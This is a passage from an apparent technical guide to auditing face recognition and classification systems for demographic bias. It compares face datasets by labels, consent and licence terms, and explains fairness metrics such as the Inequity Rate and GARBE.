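| Chicago | Black | 197 | 4% |
| Chicago | White | 183 | 2% |
| FACES | White, 19–31 | 58 | 3% |
| FACES | White, 39–55 | 56 | 5% |
| FACES | White, 69–80 | 57 | 9% |

Within the Chicago database, the classifier makes twice as many errors on Black people as on White people. If the auditor pools the two databases and compares races, the gap almost disappears. All the older people are White, so pooling mixes the effect of age with that of race and raises the White error rate to 3.8%.

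Race and age are also confounded with the other differences between the collections. The Chicago team used a white background, three lamps and a 50 mm lens, while the Berlin team used a grey background, flash and a longer lens, and shot through the glass of a teleprompter. The people photographed come from different countries, and the two teams edited their pictures differently. In the pooled set, any comparison between a young Black person and an older White person therefore also compares the two studios. Ma and colleagues said they recreated the Chicago set-up in Los Angeles partly because mixing face sets with different lighting, poses and cropping introduces confounds.

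Both collections contain young White adults, so a statistician could use the difference between 2% and 3% in the example to estimate how much harder the Berlin pictures are, and then correct for the studio. But the ages match only roughly, and the correction assumes that the Berlin studio would have made Black faces harder by the same amount. Nobody can check that assumption, because the Berlin team set up its lights and matched the brightness of its pictures using only White people.

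Even a perfect correction would not reveal the error rate for older Black people. In the example, being Black adds two points to the error rate, which doubles it. If it adds two points at every age, the rate for older Black people in the Berlin studio would be 11%, and if it doubles the rate at every age, 18%. The true figure could also be 30%, if the classifier makes especially many errors on wrinkled dark skin. The pooled data fit all three equally well. An intersectional audit is meant to find out which is right, so it can't assume one of them. The auditor needs photographs of older people who are not White, taken under the same conditions as the photographs they are compared with.

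### What studio portraits can and cannot test

Uniform conditions within a collection make differences in error rates easier to interpret. If a system makes more errors on older people in FACES, the auditor can rule out several explanations, such as that older people were photographed with worse cameras or from further away.

Wang found that a standard measure of sharpness, based on fine detail in the image, was 90% higher for older faces than for young ones in FACES. Everyone in FACES was photographed in the same studio, so the measure was probably detecting wrinkles. In web photographs, the gap might have been mistaken for a real difference in focus. Wang left the measure out when checking whether image quality explained the age gap, because adjusting for it would have removed some of the effect of age itself.

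The drawback of these portraits is that they include almost none of the conditions in which systems usually fail. Nobody is in shadow, turned away from the camera or moving. The FACES models took off their glasses, and the team accepted only people who could read a screen a metre or more away without them. Many people in their seventies could not, and someone who wears glasses all day will probably be wearing them when a care-home camera is used to read their expression.

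Studio results may also not carry over to other photographs. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested ten gender classifiers on seven collections. The classifiers were consistently accurate on the Chicago photographs, with a small gap between men and women. On three gender-balanced collections of web photographs of well-known people, the same classifier could look biased against women or against men, depending on the collection. Studio conditions can't fully explain the good Chicago results, because two of the web collections also gave high accuracy and small gaps. Still, an audit that used only the Chicago database would have made the classifiers look better than they did on some of the other collections.

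As a compromise, the auditor can blur or darken every portrait by the same amount and see which group's error rate rises fastest, much as Dooley and colleagues did with other photographs when they tested face detectors. This keeps the faces constant while the quality changes. But it is a poor test of how cameras handle dark skin, which Buolamwini and Gebru suspected as a cause of errors. A camera in a dim street sets its exposure while taking the picture. These portraits were well exposed to begin with, and editors then adjusted the colour or brightness. For the Delhi set, the editors made extra corrections where necessary to get a realistic skin tone.

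Neither collection suits an audit of face matching. Each person sat for a single session, so two pictures of the same person show the same shirt, lighting and haircut. Such pairs are much easier to match than a passport photograph and a picture taken at the gate eight years later, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) will be too low. The collections also have too few people for measuring false matches. For example, the 29 older women in FACES make only 406 different pairs. At the overall false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000 that NIST uses in its tests, an auditor would expect about 0.01 false matches among them.

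### What the licences allow

Both collections are free for research, but the Chicago Face Database's terms restrict its use in testing commercial services over the internet. The University of Chicago allows only non-commercial scientific research and forbids users to pass the photographs to third parties, including file hosting services and "cloud-based AI image manipulation services". A note from April 2024 says more broadly that releasing the material to cloud-based services violates the terms, and gives image manipulation as an example. Sending the photographs to Amazon's Rekognition for gender classification would therefore break the terms unless the university gave permission. An earlier version of the university's *Chicago Face Database* page did not mention cloud services, although it already ruled out redistribution without written consent.

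Uploading a Chicago photograph to a commercial service breaches the database's terms, however quickly the company deletes the file. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) selected commercial services partly by what they do with uploaded images, and rejected two that keep them indefinitely. That is a sensible way to protect the people in the photographs, but it would not satisfy the Chicago terms.

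Another clause forbids attempts to identify the people in the database, including "the use of CFD photographs in facial recognition software". This clearly rules out searching the web for someone's face. Read strictly, it also rules out running the photographs through any face matcher, even on the auditor's own computer. Running a gender or expression classifier on that computer seems to be allowed, because it doesn't identify anyone. A company testing a product it plans to sell would have more trouble, because such testing is hard to call non-commercial research.

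The Max Planck Institute for Human Development approves access to FACES for each person and each study. An older copy of its *FACES Database Release Agreement* forbids distributing or copying the photographs in any form, which would seem to cover uploading them to a cloud service, though it does not mention cloud services. It also forbids modifying or processing the photographs without prior agreement, and this includes cropping. Wang obtained the institute's agreement to detect, align, crop and resize the faces. Permission to crop matters because, for some of the classifiers Wang tested, the tightness of the crop affected accuracy more than the person's age did. Wang cites a 2021 study that tested four commercial expression systems on FACES, but anyone planning a similar test should ask the institute first.

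These restrictions affect products that get little outside testing. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) points out that NIST tests code that companies submit and does not directly test their cloud services. An auditor can ask the university or the institute for written permission to upload. The auditor can also ask the company for a copy of its software to run locally, but the company can refuse, and the copy may differ from the version its online customers get. Otherwise the auditor has to use photographs whose terms allow uploading, and accept less control over how they were taken.

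## Choosing photographs: sets from the web, official records, volunteers and synthesis

The Chicago Face Database and FACES are small because everyone in them had to come to a studio. Researchers have made much larger sets from web photographs and from police and electoral records. Others have paid people to send in their own pictures, or used software to generate faces of people who don't exist. The method affects how reliable the labels are, which systems an auditor can test, and whether the people in the pictures agreed to their use.

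### Faces from the web

FairFace is a web set made to correct the shortage of faces that are not White. In *FairFace* (2019), Karkkainen and Joo started from a collection of 100 million photographs uploaded to Flickr. White faces would have dominated a random sample, so they first labelled 7,125 random faces, estimated the racial mix of each country's photographs, and adjusted how many they took from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped taking pictures from the United States and Europe. The finished set has 108,501 faces, roughly balanced across seven groups: White, Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern.

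This procedure probably makes race correlate with where the photographs were taken. If most of the White faces come from the United States and Europe and most of the others from elsewhere, a gap in error rates could partly reflect different cameras or surroundings.

Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age band of each face, and at least two had to agree. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and the team dropped it if they did not agree either. The team then trained a classifier on the labels and rechecked by hand the faces where its output differed from the label. Dropping the disputed faces makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes some of the people software is most likely to misclassify.

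Researchers often use the FairFace classifier to label other datasets. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), which used it on a very large web collection, quotes its accuracy on race as 93.7% for White people and 75.4% for everyone else. These errors put many people in the wrong group, which tends to make the gaps between groups look smaller. The classifier picks the right age band only 60% of the time. Wei and colleagues measured about 86% on FACES using wider bands, such as 20–39, and most of the errors put people in a neighbouring band.

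UTKFace, another web set, has more than 20,000 faces. Karkkainen and Joo object that its makers searched the web for phrases such as "Asian boy", which may return stereotypical faces or celebrities. Its strength is its age range. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) puts 15.3% of UTKFace's faces at 12 or under and 10.1% at over 60.

These sets are still in use. *CIFA* (2026) presents a method for finding hidden groups with high error rates, and tests it on FairFace, UTKFace and CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity pictures. For sets without notes on image quality, the method estimates quality from the amount of fine detail in each picture. Wang found that a measure of fine detail picked up wrinkles in FACES, so sorting faces by this estimate may partly sort them by age.

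FairFace can't show which faces a detector misses, because its makers used a detector to find the faces. To test for missed faces, Moussi, Ronval and Nijssen (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, took 16,256 whole photographs from an existing detection benchmark and labelled each face by hand with perceived ethnicity (Asian, Black, Indian or White) and perceived sex (male or female). A detector they trained on the set did notably worse on Black people.

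### Benchmarks for matching

A test of face matching needs at least two photographs of each person, and FairFace and UTKFace do not record who is in each photograph. For years the standard benchmark was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, mostly public figures. Matching algorithms eventually reached 99.8% accuracy on it.

Merler and colleagues report that 77.4% of the faces in LFW are male and 81.2% have lighter skin. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, ran the FairFace classifier on five standard benchmarks and found that White people made up 66% of the pairs in LFW, 88% in AgeDB-30, which tests matching across ages, and 63% to 69% in the other three. The classifier's mistakes affect these percentages, but the skew toward White faces is not in doubt, since Merler and colleagues report lighter skin for 94.6% of the faces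 in AgeDB.

A high overall score on such a set can hide poor accuracy on a small group. If one group supplies 1% of the pairs, a matcher could get a fifth of that group's pairs wrong and still score 99.8% overall.

Researchers responded with balanced sets. Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) has about 12,000 people in African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian subsets. Diano and colleagues give it 40,000 images and *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) gives it about 80,000, so an auditor should report how many were in the test. Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) has 800 people and 20,000 images, according to *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025), divided by race and gender into eight groups, or 100 people per group. DemogPairs also covers race and gender but is smaller, with 600 people and 10,800 images.

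Results from RFW and BFW are not comparable, even for the same matcher at the same threshold. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* explains that RFW uses the most difficult different-person pairs within each ethnic group, while BFW uses random pairs by default. The false match rate (FMR) will therefore normally be much higher on RFW. Choosing the hardest pairs in every group doesn't make the groups equally hard, because one group may contain closer lookalikes than another.

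Groups with equal numbers of people can still differ in pose and lighting. The makers of BA-test, a set of 3,600 images in eight groups, consider these differences more important than headcounts, so they balanced head pose, brightness and image quality as well.

These benchmarks also reuse older collections, some of which developers use for training. RFW's pictures come from MS-Celeb-1M, a celebrity collection that Microsoft took offline in 2019, and developers have trained widely used matchers such as ArcFace on versions of it. A matcher may do unusually well on faces it was trained on, so the auditor has to check for people who appear in both the training and test photographs.

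### Diversity in Faces and the limits of a copyright licence

In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of descriptions of nearly a million faces from the same Flickr collection that FairFace used. Merler and colleagues argued that age, gender and skin colour could not capture how faces differ. They described each face in ten ways, including the distances between its features, its symmetry and its contrast, along with software estimates of age and gender. The set had no race labels. Merler and colleagues acknowledged that it was also not balanced, because the people who post on Flickr aren't.

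In March 2019, NBC News reported that people in the photographs had not known IBM was using them. In 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM under a state law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of face geometry. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software the same year.

The photographs had Creative Commons licences, as FairFace's do. But the copyright holder, usually the photographer, grants such a licence, and it covers copying the picture. The person in the picture may never have heard of the licence. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* says that dataset developers commonly make the mistake of believing these licences settle privacy concerns. It compares 27 datasets that researchers have used in fairness tests. The makers of seven well-known ones have withdrawn them, and only four of the 27 mention getting consent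 from the people shown.

An auditor who uses a web set risks having it withdrawn halfway through a series of tests, after which nobody else can check the results. Old copies often keep circulating, but using one means ignoring the reason the set was withdrawn.

### Police and electoral records

MORPH-II contains 55,134 US mugshots of 13,617 people, taken between 2003 and 2007. Like LFW, it is mostly male, but most of the people in it are Black, whereas most in LFW are White. Police records list 10,332 of the people in MORPH-II as Black, 2,704 as White, 547 as Hispanic, 55 as Asian (only six of them women) and 20 as "other".

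Most of these people were arrested more than once, so Yip, Bingham and colleagues (2018), in *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database*, could compare each person's records. They found conflicting birthdates for 1,779 people, or 13%. One person was listed as 23 in two pictures and 55 in another. The records also conflicted on race for 33 people, which is why the counts above add up to more than 13,617, and on gender for one.

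Yip and colleagues usually kept the birthdate that appeared most often for each person. They averaged dates less than about a year apart, and could not settle on a date for 70 people. For race, they also used the majority label where there was one. Otherwise, trained researchers decided from the pictures, so a few of the "official" labels in the cleaned set are annotators' labels. One woman whom the police had recorded as Asian, White and Black was relabelled "other".

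This method catches only contradictions between a person's records. It misses a birthdate that is wrong in the same way every time, and it can't check the 457 people who have only one record. The race errors are too few to matter much for the larger groups. The birthdate errors could matter in an audit of age estimation, so an auditor should use a cleaned version of the data or repeat the checks.

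UFPR-PEs uses electoral records instead. Brazilian candidates declare their race, gender and age when they register, and submit a portrait. Diano and colleagues collected public videos of 5,103 elected politicians and cut each one to 30 seconds. Software selected the frames that seemed to show the right person, and annotators then reviewed every frame. The dataset contains 547,519 pictures, about 107 per person. Many are blurred, compressed or taken from an angle, so they are closer than studio portraits to the images a working system receives.

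Diano and colleagues tested whether racial gaps grow as images get harder. They used each frame's similarity score against the official portrait to classify it as easy (0.60 or above), medium, or hard (0.30 or below). They then used one matcher to search the portraits for the politician in each frame. The right person came first for 99.97% of easy frames, 98.97% of medium frames and 19.10% of hard ones. Results for every racial group were close to perfect on the easy and medium frames. On the hard frames, White politicians had the highest success rate, followed by Black and *parda* politicians, with about equal rates, and then those in the "yellow" and Indigenous categories.

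These results don't establish that poor images cause racial gaps, because the frames were sorted by matcher score rather than image quality. A frame counted as hard if a matcher had given it a low score, and a low score also makes a search fail, so the hard frames were bound to do badly. In the verification test, the matcher did worse than chance on them, usually scoring the right person below a wrong one. Blur alone would push the results towards chance, not below it. A sharp picture of someone who has aged since the portrait could be classed as hard, while a blurry picture could be classed as medium.

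Sorting frames by score can also hide a gap between groups. If the matcher gives Indigenous people low scores more often, more of their frames will end up in the hard set, and a comparison within that set won't show that difference. Sorting by resolution, blur and head angle, measured without a matcher, would give a clearer answer.

The Indigenous result also looks unstable. In a second search test, with some of the people missing from the gallery, Indigenous politicians had the highest accuracy of any group. Indigenous people are 0.6% of Brazil's population, so a nationally representative set of this size would include only about 30 Indigenous people.

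### Paid volunteers

Meta's Casual Conversations sets contain videos of people who agreed to take part. The first version has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities. The second has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries, none of them in Africa or Europe. Participants gave their own age and gender, and annotators rated their skin tone. Neither version includes race labels. Most videos show a person's head and shoulders, indoors and facing the camera.

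FHIBE, which Sony AI published in 2025, is more varied. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, taken with 785 camera models. Most people sent in several pictures of themselves in different clothes and places, including some pictures that were years old. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, as well as details such as hairstyle, lighting and weather. Annotators outlined the parts of each face and body.

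Everyone pictured in Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) had to sign a consent form that covered the use of their biometric data and the publication of their images. Sony's team used an image generator to paint over bystanders and checked the results by hand. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, say that Sony will then remove their pictures and tell every user to delete the old version. An auditor should record which version a test used, since a later one may contain different people.

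The consent rules also excluded some people. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. Residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for excluding the four US states, though people sued IBM in one of them, Illinois.

Paying people attracted fraud. Half of the participants who sent in pictures of themselves earned at least 12 times the local minimum wage for their time. Sony's team removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people because of signs that the sender was not the person in the picture. It then searched more thoroughly for a random 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them online. At that rate, several dozen more may remain among the people it did not check. The removed pictures more often showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people with European,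 American or Oceanian ancestry. The recruiting companies had offered more money for hard-to-find groups, including older people, which gave impostors a reason to send in pictures of them.

The team bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent another $450,000 on checks, legal work and a data platform. That comes to about $74 per photograph in the final set, not counting the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on it.

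When specialists relabelled a sample of the images, their agreement with the original labels for apparent skin tone was only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest of any label they checked. The set calls its six skin tones Fitzpatrick types, a name Howard and colleagues would object to because participants chose from six colours and did not answer questions about sunburn.

The terms allow both companies and academics to use FHIBE, but only for evaluation and for developing tools that detect or reduce bias. They forbid using the set to predict people's gender or race. They also forbid using it to evaluate emotion recognition, tools that sort people into groups by their biometric data, or anything meant for law enforcement. Auditors can therefore use FHIBE to test a face detector or the face matcher in a phone, but not several of the systems that people most want audited, such as police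 search systems and expression classifiers.

### What the FHIBE tests found

Sony's team ran existing models on the set, and the results varied by model. The face detector RetinaFace did about equally well on all six skin tones, scoring 0.79 or 0.80 out of 1 for how completely and precisely it found faces. The other detector, MTCNN, scored 0.63 on the darkest skin and 0.72 on the second lightest. Both did somewhat worse on people aged 60 and over than on those aged 18 to 29.

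The detectors also did better on people who use "she" than on those who use "he". For RetinaFace, baldness was part of the reason. Similarly, a model that labels the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. Most datasets have no labels for baldness or facial hair colour, so an auditor using those datasets would have seen the gender and age gaps but not these reasons for them.

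*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* tested three face-matching models, setting the threshold separately for each group so that every group had a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. The table gives the false non-match rate (FNMR), calculated from the success rates in the paper's supplement.

| Matcher | "She" | "He" | Darkest skin | Lightest skin | 18–29 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
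| FaceNet | 40% | 18% | 17% | 40% | 21% | 24% |
| ArcFace | 13% | 2% | 2% | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| CurricularFace | 3% | 1% | 1% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

All three matchers missed more matches between photographs of the same person for women than for men, assuming pronouns are a reliable guide to gender. The team traced this to hairstyles, which varied more between one woman's photographs than between one man's. The matchers also missed more matches for people with the lightest skin than for those with the darkest, but the lightest-skinned group had only 69 people, so something other than skin tone may be responsible. Because each group had its own threshold, the results can't show whether a phone or passport gate with one threshold for everyone would falsely match some groups more often.

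Two datasets can give opposite results. Software that detects whole people did better on darker skin in FHIBE, but better on lighter skin in FACET, a large set of licensed photographs. One of the detectors showed no significant difference by skin tone on the FHIBE pictures in which most of the body was visible. The contradiction probably came from how much of each person was hidden.

FHIBE's photographs are still easier for models to analyze than many on the web. People tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the picture, and on many tasks the models did better on FHIBE than on web sets. The models' error rates in use may therefore be higher than their error rates on FHIBE.

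### Generated faces

Image generators seem to offer a way around both the need for consent and the scarcity of photographs of some groups, since an auditor could request images of 500 Pacific Islanders over 75. In SynthFaces, one model generates a face template for a given race, gender and age, and a second turns the template into a portrait. After filters remove portraits with visible flaws, other generators place each imaginary person in about ten scenes. The set has about 150,000 images, nearly balanced by race and gender but less so by age. Karpukhin and colleagues made it for training and tuning other models, not for audits.

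The set is balanced only by label. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that variety within each group depends on the generators, which learned from unbalanced photographs. They found that for some combinations of race and age that were rare in the training data, the imaginary people looked too much alike. They removed many of the lookalikes, which made the set less balanced. In an audit of false matches, lookalikes would raise the group's FMR, and the auditor might blame the matcher for a fault in the pictures. The templates also follow the format of one matcher, ArcFace, so the set would be a poor choice for comparing ArcFace with other matchers.

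Researchers have found similar problems in other generated sets, mostly by training matchers on them and testing the matchers on real people. *Beyond Real Faces* reports that such matchers favoured Caucasian people on RFW, whichever generated set they were trained on. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* found that the gap between the best and worst groups on BFW was larger after training on generated faces than on real ones. This is indirect evidence about using generated faces for testing, but it suggests that they carry less information about some groups than about others.

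Karpukhin and colleagues found that a matcher trained on a version of their own set had smaller relative gaps between races than one trained on a competing set of generated faces. But it was much less accurate, averaging 76% across five benchmarks, compared with 94% for the other. When a matcher misses many people in every group, one group's miss rate has less room to be several times the average.

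A generated face also has no true age or self-reported race. If a generator produces a 50-year-old with white hair when asked for a 70-year-old, the face will be labeled 70 and an age estimate of 50 will be marked wrong. Some consent problems remain too, because generators are trained on photographs of real people, many of whom were never asked. Generated faces are more useful for experiments that change one feature and keep the rest of the face the same.

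### The sets side by side

| Set | People | Images | Source of labels | Race groups | Ages | Consent | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Not recorded | 108,501 | Crowd workers | 7 | 0–2 to 70+ | No | Photo licences allow commercial use |
| UTKFace | Not recorded | Over 20,000 | Software, checked by a person | 4 plus "others" | Babies to over 60 | No | Non-commercial research |
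| RFW | 12,000 | 40,000–80,000 | Existing public data | 4 | No labels | No | Check terms, including the source's |
| BFW | 800 | 20,000 | Existing public data | 4 | No labels | No | Check terms, including the source's |
| DemogPairs | 600 | 10,800 | Existing public data | 3 | No labels | No | Check terms, including the source's |
| Diversity in Faces | Not recorded | 970,000 | Mostly software | None | Estimated | No | Released for research; lawsuits followed |
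| MORPH-II | 13,617 | 55,134 | Police records | 4 plus "other" | 16–77 | No | Non-commercial |
| UFPR-PEs | 5,103 | 547,519 frames | Self-declared | 5 | 18 and over | No (public officials) | Academic, on request |
| Casual Conversations 1 | 3,011 | 45,186 videos | Self-reported; annotators for skin tone | None | Adults | Yes | Meta's licence |
| Casual Conversations 2 | 5,567 | 26,467 videos | Self-reported; annotators for skin tone | None | Adults | Yes | Meta's licence |
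| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 | Self-reported | 5 ancestry regions | 18–75 | Yes, can withdraw | Evaluation, with many exclusions |
| SynthFaces | About 15,000, imaginary | About 150,000 | Chosen by the makers | 7 | Children to old age | Not for the training photographs | Licence not settled |

The sets with the most people have the weakest consent, and FHIBE, which has the strongest, includes fewer than 2,000 people. To test a gender or expression classifier, an auditor will often end up using FairFace, despite its guessed labels, because FHIBE's terms forbid the test and the Chicago portraits are too uniform. For testing a matcher, FHIBE has better labels than RFW or BFW, but Hutiri and Hoag advise leaving out its two-person pictures. The same person may have one identity number as the main subject and another as a companion, so a correct match between the two would count as a false match.

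### Groups that stay small in every set

Children appear mainly in the web sets. FHIBE, Casual Conversations and UFPR-PEs contain only adults, and MORPH-II starts at 16. If the percentages from Merler and colleagues are right, UTKFace has about 3,700 faces aged 12 or under, but those ages are estimates. None of the sets has verified ages for people aged 13 to 15, so testers cannot use them to measure how often an age check would mistake a 15-year-old for an adult.

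Few people in these datasets are over 70. The oldest person in FHIBE is 75, and the oldest in MORPH-II is 77. FHIBE has 6,057 images of people aged 18 to 29 but only 484 of people aged 60 and over. Its matching test had 57 people in that oldest band, so any ancestry group within it must be small. FHIBE does include some of the older African and Asian people who are missing from the Chicago database and FACES, but probably too few to detect anything except a very large gap.

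Indigenous and Pacific peoples are almost absent from these datasets. Karkkainen and Joo planned to include Native Americans and Pacific Islanders in FairFace, but dropped both categories because they found so few examples. FHIBE has 96 images of people with Oceanian ancestry, a category that also covers Australia and New Zealand. Only 11 of these people were in the matching test. ArcFace recognized them 72% of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the estimate is too imprecise to be useful. FHIBE also has no category for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas because its ancestry labels are regions, so a Quechua speaker and a descendant of Spanish settlers could both choose "South America".

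Groups defined by both age and ancestry are smaller still. People aged 60 and over made up about 4% of the FHIBE matching test. If the 11 people with Oceanian ancestry had the same mix of ages, the expected number aged 60 or over would be less than one. An auditor who needs older Pacific people will have to recruit them, and will probably pay more than Sony's average and spend a large part of the budget on verifying their identities.

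## Computing the gap between groups and its uncertainty

After running the system, the auditor has a count of errors for each group. Two reasonable ways of computing a gap from those counts can lead to opposite conclusions about which system is fairer. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, because a different sample of people would have given different counts.

### Differences and ratios

The main reference is ISO/IEC 19795-10 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2024). It covers matching but not software that guesses gender, age or emotion, although most of the arithmetic also works for that software. The standard accepts either a difference or a ratio as a measure of the gap between two groups. If the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 10% for group A and 20% for group B, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2.

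The difference shows how many people the gap affects. If 100,000 travellers from each group use a passport gate with those rates, the gate wrongly rejects 10,000 more people from group B.

The ratio is more informative than the difference when both rates are tiny, as false match rates (FMRs) usually are. An FMR of 0.001% in one group and 0.04% in another differ by only 0.039 percentage points, but the second group is falsely matched 40 times as often. In a search of a gallery of 1,000 photographs, these FMRs would give false positive identification rates of about 1% and 33%, by the formula given earlier for $N$ independent comparisons.

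The difference and the ratio between two groups' error rates can move in opposite directions as systems improve. In the FHIBE tests, FaceNet missed 40% of matches for people who use "she" and 18% for people who use "he". CurricularFace missed 3% and 1%. The difference fell from 22 points to 2, while the ratio, on these rounded figures, rose from about 2 to 3. CurricularFace missed fewer matches for both groups, so a report that gave only the ratio would be misleading. It is safest to publish the error rates alongside both measures.

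ISO leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable, but it requires testers to state in their plan, before the test, what size of gap they are interested in.

### One threshold for everyone

The standard recommends applying a single threshold to all groups, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*. As the earlier example of groups A and B showed, separate thresholds can hide a gap in the audit that remains when the system is used. If a tester sets each group's threshold to give the same FMR, part of the hidden gap appears as a gap in FNMR. This happens because groups with high similarity scores between different people need a stricter threshold, which rejects more of their genuine matches.

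Academic papers usually use a method that makes the gap look even smaller. They choose the threshold that gives each group its highest accuracy, then report how much those accuracies vary. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* calls the results "overly optimistic" and discourages the practice, but includes such figures for comparison with older work.

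Researchers can use group-specific thresholds to measure how well a matcher separates people within a group. Auditors should also use them when a product applies a different threshold to each group. Such a product has to know or guess each user's group, and the audit should include any errors in its guesses.

The developer may have set the threshold using a population unlike the one in the audit, and the gap between groups may change at a different threshold. A careful tester reports results at the threshold in use and at one or two others.

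### The summary metrics

A difference and a ratio are enough to compare two groups, but testers often want one number when there are eight or fifty. For example, suppose System 1 is tested on four groups of equal size. At a single threshold, its invented FMRs for the groups are 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0004, and its FNMR is 2% in every group.

The simplest summary is the worst-to-best ratio. If $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are the error rates of the $n$ groups, it is

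$$\frac{\max_i e_i}{\min_i e_i}.$$

The ratio for System 1's FMRs is 40, which is realistic. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) found that ratios of 40 to 50 were typical among 126 algorithms that NIST had tested on mugshots. The ratio's weakness is that it depends on the best group, where errors are rarest and the estimate is least reliable. If the best group's rate were 0.000005, the ratio would double to 80, even with every other group's rate unchanged. If that group had no errors, the ratio would be undefined.

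Dividing by the geometric mean of all the groups reduces this problem:

$$\frac{\max_i e_i}{\left(e_1 e_2\cdots e_n\right)^{1/n}}.$$

System 1 scores 6.8, and halving the best group's rate would raise the score only to 8.1. But the score is harder to interpret, because it also depends on how many groups do badly. If three groups have an FMR of 0.00001 and one has 0.0004, the score is 15.9. If three groups have the higher rate and one has the lower, the score drops to 2.5, so the system looks fairer when more groups have the high error rate. A single group with no errors also makes the geometric mean zero and the score undefined.

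Researchers at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), which combines both kinds of error:

$$\text{FDR}=1-\left[\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{FMR}}+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{FNMR}}\right].$$

Each $\Delta$ is the largest difference between any two groups, and $\alpha$ is the weight the tester gives to false matches. A score of 1 is ideal. With equal weights, System 1 scores $1-0.5\times0.00039$, or about 0.9998, so a 40-fold gap in false matches has almost no effect on the score.

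FNMRs are usually measured in percents and FMRs in thousandths of a percent, so the FNMR difference determines the result when the two differences are added. Howard and colleagues found that more than 95% of the 126 algorithms scored between 0.9 and 1 with equal weights. The false-match term typically mattered as much as the false-non-match term only when $\alpha$ was above 0.99, so a tester who chose 0.8 to show strong concern about false matches would have barely changed the result.

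NIST's Inequity Rate (IR) avoids this by multiplying ratios:

$$\text{IR}=\left(\frac{\max_i \text{FMR}_i}{\min_i \text{FMR}_i}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{\max_i \text{FNMR}_i}{\min_i \text{FNMR}_i}\right)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The ideal IR is 1. With equal weights, System 1 scores $\sqrt{40}\times\sqrt{1}$, or 6.3. The IR has no upper limit, so it's hard to say whether 6.3 is bad without comparing it with other systems. The 126 algorithms ranged from 2.4 to 26.4. The IR also has the same problem with zeros as the ratios it is built from.

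Howard and colleagues offered a replacement, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and here it measures inequality of error rates:

$$G=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|e_i-e_j|}{2n^2\bar e},\qquad \text{GARBE}=\alpha\,G_{\text{FMR}}+(1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{FNMR}},$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the group rates. $G$ is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. For System 1, $G_{\text{FMR}}$ is 0.77, close to the median of 0.74 for the 126 algorithms, and GARBE with equal weights is 0.38.

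GARBE can handle a group with no errors, and it stays between 0 and 1. Of the three combined scores, only GARBE meets all the criteria set out by Howard and colleagues, who also designed it. They warn that a tester can lower the score by merging groups. Merging the best and worst groups in System 1 would create a group with an FMR of 0.000205 and reduce $G_{\text{FMR}}$ from 0.77 to 0.52. It would also reduce simpler metrics, such as the worst-to-best ratio, which would fall from 40 to 6.8. This is one more reason to fix the groups before seeing the results.

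System 2, invented for comparison with System 1, has the same FMR in every group and an FNMR of 2% in three groups and 3% in the fourth.

| Metric | Ideal | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-to-best ratio, FMR | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Worst-to-best ratio, FNMR | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Worst to geometric mean, FMR | 1 | 6.8 | 1 |
| Worst to geometric mean, FNMR | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.995 |
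| Inequity Rate | 1 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| GARBE | 0 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

System 1 is fairer according to the FDR, while the IR and GARBE strongly favour System 2. The FDR's ranking might be reasonable for unlocking phones, since one extra rejection in a hundred is a noticeable nuisance and false matches are rare in every group. For a police search, I would prefer the ranking given by the IR and GARBE. None of the combined scores accounts for how the system will be used, except through a weight that the tester has to choose.

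A combined score such as GARBE also does not show which groups have the most errors of each type. An auditor needs to know if, for example, Black people have the most false matches and White people the most false non-matches.

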